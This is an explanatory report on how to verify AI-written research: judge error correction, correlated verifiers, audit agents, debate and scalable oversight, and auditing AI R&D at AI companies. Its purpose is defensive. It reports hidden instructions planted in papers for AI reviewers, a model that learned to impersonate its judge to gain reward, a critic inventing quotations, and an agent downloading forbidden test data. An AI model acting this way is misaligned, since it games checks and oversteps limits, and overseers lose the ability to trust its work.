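The uncorrected pass rate overstates the share of sound reports when that share is low and understates it when the share is high, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the judge in this example, the error switches direction when two-thirds of reports are sound. Uncorrected pass rates also understate differences between contractors. If one contractor's share of sound reports is ten percentage points higher than another's, this judge's pass rates will differ by only seven points.

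The same paper gives a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of labels. Leaving out some small adjustments, the standard error is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*),

where *n* is the number of reports the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of unsound and sound reports that people labelled. With 1,000 graded reports and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval around 29% runs from roughly 19% to 38%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-pass rate, so the ministry should use any further labels on unsound reports.

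Dividing by *s* − *f* magnifies every error in the inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small. For the AI Scientist's automated reviewer, the difference was only 31 percentage points (83% − 52%), so a one-point error in the pass rate would become an error of more than three points in the estimate.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new reports as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a judge that decided whether comments from two reviewers were similar. In the labelled sample, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates for 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human comments, which the labelled sample did not contain. They call the assumption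 plausible but untested. A ministry that measured its judge on last year's agents would be taking a bigger risk, because a newer agent may write unsound reports that are harder to detect.

Human labels contain errors too. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study of misattributed numbers, the main annotator relabelled 20 earlier items without seeing the first labels, and the new labels matched the first ones on only 75% of the items. The ministry should have two people independently label at least part of the sample and settle their disagreements before it measures the judge's errors.

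### What can sway a judge

When a judge compares two answers, the order in which it reads them may influence its verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. An evaluator can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Grading one report at a time against a rubric avoids this problem.

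Length can matter even more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues told the same model to write more briefly or at greater length, and its win rate, as scored by an AI judge, ranged from 23% to 64%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 42% to 52%. Both experiments used older models, so a ministry shouldn't assume that its own judge has biases of the same size. It can test for length bias by giving the judge a short and a long version of a report with identical facts.

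Fluent writing can hide the loss of a crucial fact or step. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which researchers made 2,400 answers worse. On average, five AI judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. Newer judges can still mistake the appearance of scholarship for an argument. In *Into the Unknown*, one scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. GPT-6 Astra confidently rated the same discussion as substantive, on the grounds that the paper compared its method with several named alternatives.

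Authors can also plant text in a report to influence the judge, sometimes where a human reader won't see it. In July 2025 the news organisation Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. The ministry can give the judge only the text that a person would see and, before using the judge, test whether planted text influences it. Any attempt to instruct the judge is a good reason to reject a submission and investigate its author.

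### GPT-6 Astra as judge of its own papers

Earlier experiments had found that language models can recognise and prefer their own writing. This was a worry for *Into the Unknown*, because GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and ranked its own first.

Lee and colleagues tested the judge against the scientists who had proposed the research problems. Each scientist read and commented on three anonymous papers, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers split these comments into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the judge agreed with it.

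| What the scientists assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, of those covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its stated goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The judge did well on the question that the rubrics were built to answer. But none of the papers was by GPT-6 Astra, so the study can't show whether the judge favours its own papers. The study also began with the scientists' criticisms, so it is a better test of whether the judge notices faults than of whether it wrongly criticises sound work. None of the three questions required the scientists to compare a paper with its code and logs. The finding that 114 papers failed on integrity therefore rests mainly on the AI judge, though the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced by hand support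 part of it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The judges disagreed on eight papers, of which Opus 5.5 passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one. If they were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The share of rubric items failed per paper was also 5.4 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5 (p = 0.014), which is stronger evidence that it was more lenient.

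| Developer of the agent that wrote the papers | Papers | Items failed by GPT-6 Astra | Items failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put the three groups in the same order, and Anthropic's model found even fewer faults in OpenAI's papers than OpenAI's model did. This result and the number checker's results make it unlikely that OpenAI's agents led only because an OpenAI model graded them. The size of their lead is less certain, because the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic papers was about 13 points under the OpenAI judge and 7 under the Anthropic judge. Each judge may have favoured its own developer's agents, but with so few papers, the difference could also be due to chance.

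The judges also used different agent software and had different access to files, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Nobody settled the 438 items they disagreed on, so the study can't establish which judge was more accurate. Anyone who quotes a pass rate from an AI judge should name the judge and its software, because changing them could double the rate.

### When two verifiers make the same mistake

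A second judge is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. If two verifiers each miss a share *m* of faults and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

Two verifiers that each miss 20% of faults will both miss 4% of faults if their errors are independent, but 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the batch of 1,000 reports, 64% of those that passed a single verifier would be sound. That share would rise to 89% for reports that passed two independent verifiers, but only to 74% if the verifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.5.

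Studies of recent models have found correlations of about this size. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Independent models would do so about a third of the time if each question had three equally likely wrong answers. The correlation was higher among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

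Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two responses and compared their answers with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors, since the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

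Wrong labels may explain some of the errors that judges share. If the trusted answer to a question is wrong, every judge that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few wrong labels made little difference. For judges that seem to be wrong only 8% of the time, a few wrong labels could account for many of the shared errors.

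The researchers convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

By this measure, the three leading judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and the ten weaker judges, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, to about 3.5. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong judges tend to make different mistakes. More independence did not always make the verdicts more accurate. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. On another, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

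Shared errors can also make a weak comparison look convincing. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of responses, an analyst who treats the 1,000 votes as independent will understate the uncertainty. In one part of the study, this mistake produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of samples where a test that counted each pair once found none.

Different kinds of AI judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built to make decisions, and the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. The study found only small gains from having the cheaper model grade everything and pass doubtful cases to a larger one, an approach a ministry might consider to save money.

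A review by a different model can still help. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. The gain may come from the other model's ability as much as from its independence, because two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model did no better than a review by the original model. The study is a single-author preprint, and Song had to exclude one set of sessions because nobody could confirm that a model had produced the results, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

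A checker that takes its information from the work it is checking shares any errors in that information. Claude Fable 5's program for checking that its runs were complete took its list of runs from the faulty launch script. Running the program a hundred times, or having a different model run it, would have given the same misleading result of 41 out of 41.

### DiscoveryAgent's audit agents

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Stanford University, describe a research system designed to save every query, result and version of the code at each step of an investigation. Audit agents, which take no part in the research, can search these records. A scientist can ask an audit agent for the evidence behind a claim, have it reproduce a result, or return the project to an earlier state.

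To test the audit agents, the team took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did the same with the work of two other research systems. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to find the false claims. The team scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims the auditor flagged.

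The auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 when it had DiscoveryAgent's full records and 0.268 when it had only the written report. The lower score means it found at most about three in ten of the false claims. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. Scores for the other two systems' records fell between 0.268 and 0.965, and they dropped when a less capable model did the auditing.

The auditors' mistakes show why the organisation of the records matters. In one of the other systems' records, a dataset's summary only pointed to the file containing the correct figure, and three of six auditors missed that the false report gave 58.7% instead of 44.3%. In another case, the false report left out a warning that the researchers had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence for this was scattered across separate experiments, and all three auditors missed the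 omission.

The high score also depends on half the claims being false. An auditor that caught 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flagged 3.5% of true ones would get the same F1, but in a report where only 5% of claims are false, about four in ten of its flags would be false alarms. The false claims in the test were all ones that contradicted the records. A claim that matches its records but comes from a badly designed experiment could still pass.

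In a second test, eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, while the other four also had an audit agent and the full research records. Those with the agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for those without it. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny, and the test can't show how much of the benefit came from the agent and how much from the records. In one session, the agent withdrew a supposed statistical error after a reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper. Queen and colleagues did not measure how often it would withdraw a correct finding when challenged.

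The audit agents also found a serious fault that nobody had planted. During a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data despite instructions to avoid it. An audit agent traced the download to one round of research. The team restored the state saved before that round, blocked the download, and reran the later rounds. Without the saved states, they might have had to discard the whole project.

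### Choosing, testing and replacing a verifier

A ministry should choose its judge by testing several candidates on the same labelled reports, drawn from the kind of work it expects to receive. If it wants two judges, it should count the unsound reports that both approve, because this directly shows how much protection the second judge adds. Using a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the report is a sensible precaution against self-preference, but the count of shared mistakes is better evidence of independence than a difference in developer.

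Ordinary programs should do the checks they can do reliably, such as comparing completed runs with the original plan. For the remaining checks, the AI judge should have the full records and cite a file for every finding so that a person can check it.

The ministry should also limit resubmissions. If an unsound report had an independent 20% chance of passing each time, a contractor who could submit it five times would have a 67% chance of getting it passed. Repeated verdicts on the same report won't be fully independent, but a contractor who sees the judge's comments can revise the report to satisfy the judge without fixing the research.

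Once the judge is in use, planted faults can show whether it is getting worse. Suppose the ministry slips 50 of them into the reports each quarter, and the judge normally catches 80%. If the ministry investigates whenever the judge catches 34 or fewer, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If the judge's catch rate falls to 60%, the ministry will have about a 90% chance of noticing each quarter. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so people should also recheck a random sample of the reports that the judge passed.

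The judge's errors need to be measured again after any change to its model, its instructions or the software around it, and whenever a new research agent is introduced. The contract should require the judge's supplier to announce changes to the judge in advance. When the ministry replaces a judge, the old and new ones should grade the same labelled reports for a while. Otherwise, a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 40% might look like better research when the new judge is only more lenient.

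A person should read any report that an important decision depends on, whatever the judge's verdict. Anyone whose report is rejected also needs a way to appeal to a person, because even the fairly good judge in the worked example rejected 29 sound reports out of 286.

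## Checking work that the checkers cannot follow themselves

To measure an AI judge's error rates, people have to label some reports as sound or unsound, and the labels are useless if those people can't tell the difference. Suppose the flood agent's next method rests on mathematics that none of the ministry's forecasters understands. If the method contains a subtle mistake, the forecasters may label the report sound and the judge may pass it, in which case the ministry will count the judge's verdict as correct.

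The AI judge is also likely to be weakest on such work. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to look for shortcuts in models' correct answers to science problems, and the judges tended to miss them on problems beyond their own ability. Requiring a human signature doesn't solve this. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that mandated oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking.

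Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. The main proposals replace the question "Is this work right?" with one the overseer can answer.

### Giving the checker an easier question

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and each tries to convince a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system has written a large change to a program and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing its steps, and the second objects to one step that relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second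 replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program. Debate works only if lies are harder to defend than to expose and the debaters can narrow a flaw down to something the judge can check.

An AI-written critique is roughly the first half of such a debate. One model lists the faults in a piece of work, and people confirm or reject them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained models to criticise code that other models had written. Evaluators preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone, with fewer false reports. The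 method assumes that people can recognise a fault once the model points it out. If the model finds nothing, people learn little, because it may have missed a fault.

People can also break the work into parts small enough to check. Iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) briefly describes, combines answers to easy subquestions into an answer to a hard one and trains a model on the result. In the flood study, one person might check the dates in the data and another might check a single formula. This approach assumes that every error is visible within at least one part. Both checkers could miss a formula that is correct but meant for a different kind of river.

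Prover–verifier training is meant to make the work itself easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers trained a strong model to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model could judge. They also trained it to write wrong solutions that would fool the small model, so that the small model learned to reject them. Human readers became better at checking the honest solutions but worse at catching the deceptive ones. The honest solutions were also correct less often than those of a model trained only for correct answers.

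Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form. Both versions assume that people can follow what a small model can. The second also works only if the rewritten solution is faithful to the original.

### Why a weak judge could be enough in theory

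Suppose a board game lasts 40 moves, with ten choices at each move. Finding out by brute force whether the first player can always win would require examining up to 10^40 possible games. Two debaters who play perfectly can settle the question in front of a judge by playing one game. If the first player can force a win, the debater who makes that claim will win against any opponent, and the judge only needs to know the rules and follow 40 moves.

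Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning its working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With two perfect debaters, such a judge can correctly decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. With only a written proof and nobody to contest it, the same judge could decide the problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a very small part of the debate.

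The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move. Neither is true of real debaters, and this turned out to matter a great deal.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people, many on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

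The dishonest debater starts with a false answer and supports it with a related claim that sounds reasonable and has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After ten independent claims, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is false, but nobody knows which. The honest debater can only insist that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart.

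Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime but that nobody has publicly factored. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify it could use that ability to factor the number. A judge would probably see through this trick, but the physics arguments were much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

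They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. That excludes a lot of real expertise, because an expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different form of debate to handle flawed arguments in which neither side can locate the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has built such an argument, the estimator can give low probabilities throughout, and the prover will be unable to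 show that any of them is unreasonable.

Some correct arguments will also lose. An argument with 20 independent steps has an 82% chance of being right if each step is 99% likely to be right, but only a 36% chance if each is 95% likely. A judge who cannot distinguish 95% from 99% should not rely on such an argument. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Even without this condition, an honest estimator can beat a false argument on average. A government that used the protocol would sometimes have to reject good advice because there was no stable argument for it. The guarantee also applies only to systems that play close to their best strategies, and training may not produce such systems.

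### Debates in front of people

Early experiments hid information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a story, and the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions.

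Researchers call the single-adviser arrangement "consultancy". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. This would apply to a ministry that can only question the agent that wrote its flood study.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 after seeing arguments supplied by GPT-4o. Half of the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% were still right at the end.

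The judges also stated how confident they were. The Brier score for these statements is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *o* is 1 if the judge was right and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

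Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and did not rise after consultancy. The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is poor, since guessing would get 50%. The published percentages imply about 92 judges in this part of the study, which gives a 95% interval of 47 to 67% around the 57.6% figure. Majority votes were somewhat more accurate, at 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Letting groups discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

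Rhetoric can influence these verdicts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only versions that swayed at least one of six AI models, so a randomly chosen trick would probably have less effect. But a debater trained to win would select its tricks in much the same way.

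### Debates in front of AI judges

Results with AI judges have been less consistent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate generally beat consultancy, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win raised a judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade brought no such gain.

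Carro and colleagues also put their debates before AI judges. The table sets some of their results beside those for people.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
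| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% → 47.5% | not tested |

AI judges can be more accurate than people even when they improve less. GPT-5.2 finished 33 points ahead of the people in the same study. It had less room to improve because it already knew most of the answers, perhaps from its training data, but that knowledge would not help it judge research that is new to everyone. When Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to hold false beliefs in half of the cases, so that they started near 50%, two of the five commercial models improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

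Discussion among AI judges can lead a panel away from the correct answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time when they were right, but only 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, with outvoted judges abandoning right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time.

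*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. The study paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on coding and logic problems. In three of five pairs, adding a critic made the judge clearly more accurate than consultancy did, and reduced its false passes by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Later rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

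Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, though *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes similar gains in mathematics. A ministry could buy one independent critique for much less than a full debate, and use problems with known answers to test whether its judge checks the objections.

### Training against the judge

Judging is harder when a model trains against the judge, because the model gets thousands of attempts to find what the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

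The researchers then added a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and was much more stable as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small two-point improvement, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to cheat, winning almost every time without a word limit by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Against an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Limits of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. These results come from mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion may be harder to tell from sound reasoning in other fields.

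Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar failure without any model training, when researchers generated several answers and kept the one an AI judge rated highest. A ministry does the same thing when it collects ten flood studies and picks the one its AI judge rates highest.

### Testing a verifier without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers. Researchers usually choose problems that experts can solve but the judge can't, and test whether the method brings the judge's answers closer to the experts'. Such experiments can't show what happens when the work is beyond the experts too, so a verifier needs indirect tests for that work.

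People who plant an error know where it is, even if they could never have found it themselves. If a verifier finds *m* of *M* planted errors along with *n* genuine ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the work originally contained about

*n* × *M*/*m*

genuine errors. A verifier that finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 12 genuine ones has probably missed about three. But people can't plant a subtle flaw in reasoning they don't understand, and they may not be able to confirm that the 12 errors are genuine.

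A strong AI system could plant the errors instead, but they might be too obvious. When Kenton and colleagues told their model to give wrong answers, it initially made unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and sometimes revealed the instruction. It is safer to treat the catch rate for planted errors as an upper limit on the rate for genuine ones.

Governments can check an AI system's predictions against what happens, even if they can't follow its reasoning. The ministry can compare the flood agent's forecasts with the river without understanding the agent's mathematics. Suppose the agent makes 50 independent forecasts and claims a 90% chance of being right on each. If the ministry investigates whenever 40 or fewer come true, an agent as accurate as it claims has about a 2% chance of being investigated, while one that is right only 75% of the time has about an 84% chance.

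Fifty good forecasts of ordinary floods are weak evidence that a system can forecast a once-a-century flood. A system can also be right for the wrong reasons and then fail when conditions change. The worst case is a system that can identify which of its claims people will eventually be able to check, and is careful only about those.

The ministry could also give the same questions to independently built systems. If two systems give different answers to 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 10% or more. But agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error rates, because AI systems often make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

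### Who verifies the verifier?

If the ministry uses one AI system to check another, it needs a reason to trust the checker. If that reason comes from a third system, the ministry needs a reason to trust the third. The chain of checks must go on forever, return to a system that was being checked, or stop at something the ministry accepts without a further check.

One reply is that checking work is often easier than producing it, so each verifier can be weaker than the system it checks. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 8,633 is 89 × 97, though finding the two factors takes longer. This works best when the author can point to something specific. It fails for claims that something is absent, such as a claim that a long study contains no serious error, because the checker may have to search everything. Obfuscated arguments are hard to check for this reason. Elasky and colleagues also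 cite earlier findings that larger models write work that is harder to criticise, although they are also better critics.

Another reply is that independent checks accumulate. In the theory of debate, for example, an early version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers, who later became co-authors, found and corrected the error. But several checks on the same work help only if they don't all miss the same errors, and when each check relies on the one before it, reliability can fall with every step.

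*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examined chains in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next checker. It estimated that when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and 9 to 14% of the time in three other games. A chess player with a 400-point advantage would expect to score about 91%. These estimates come from simple games and aren't forecasts for real systems, but they give little reason to trust a long chain of AI verifiers.

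Some chains of verification end in a measurement or a mechanical check rather than a verifier's opinion. A river gauge records the same level however an AI judge rated the forecast, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the gauge works and that the formal statement being proved means what they intended, but they can do this without following the research.

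This reply covers only claims that reach such an endpoint. The gauge can test a forecast of next week's water level, but it can't show whether the ministry should have evacuated a town that turned out to be safe. That depends on what the ministry could have known at the time and how it weighs a false alarm against a missed flood.

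## Auditing AI research done by AI inside AI companies

Governments cannot check the research that AI companies do to build their next models as they would check a flood study they commissioned. With the flood study, they can demand the code and the log before paying, and later compare the forecast with actual river levels. An AI company picks its own research questions, its agents run many of the experiments, and most of the results stay inside the company. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on this automation as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

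The research can also change faster than an auditor can study it. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

Mistakes in AI research can pass from one model to the next. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a training method makes models more honest, another copy of the same model approves the study, and the company uses the method. The resulting model may then do and check the next round of research, so the mistake could affect every later study, whereas an error in a flood study would affect only one ministry's warnings.

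### What the companies publish

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development (R&D) its model, Claude, does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

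By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were.

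Anthropic therefore relied on Claude both to collect the evidence about Claude's role and to judge it, which risks the biases of AI judges. AL3 and AL4 are also hard to tell apart, because a rater has to decide whether a person directed the work closely or only supervised it. If 90% of the work truly belongs at AL3 or AL4, and the rater wrongly puts one in ten AL3 tasks at AL4, the true share that Claude leads would be about 19%, not 26%. That error could not explain the whole rise from under 1%, provided Anthropic rated February's work in the same way.

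An outsider could check the index by having two people who haven't seen Claude's ratings rate 200 randomly chosen tasks from the original work records. This would give the share to within about six percentage points. The outsider would also need to know how much each task counts, because if all tasks count equally, a company can raise its score by splitting the tasks that AI leads into smaller ones.

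OpenAI's main claim, made in *Research acceleration* in September 2026, is that by its own measurements it has achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The claim is hard to assess because it depends on how much help counts as direction and on how many tasks failed. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it needs a clearer test before then.

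| Published figure | Records an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D | The task list and its weights, the work records behind a random sample, and Claude's ratings |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | Every task given to the agents, including failures, and a log of human interventions |
| Anthropic's monitor blocks one agent decision in 47,000 | The monitor's log, and a sample of the decisions it allowed |
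| Safety work gets 6% of Anthropic's R&D computing power | Records of every computing job, and the rules for calling a job "safety" |

The last two figures also come from Anthropic's September disclosures. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out. The low share of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot of bad behaviour. If one in 10,000 of the allowed decisions were harmful, an auditor relying on random checks alone would have to review about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Testing the monitor with harmless imitations of bad behaviour would be better.

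A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. An auditor should therefore also sample the flagged transcripts that no person sees.

The 6% for safety covers a single week in July. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without using many chips. That is a fair point about comparing companies, but an auditor could still use the figure to see whether one company's share rises or falls, if the auditor chose the weeks and the company kept its definition of safety work fixed.

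### Two estimates of Anthropic's pace

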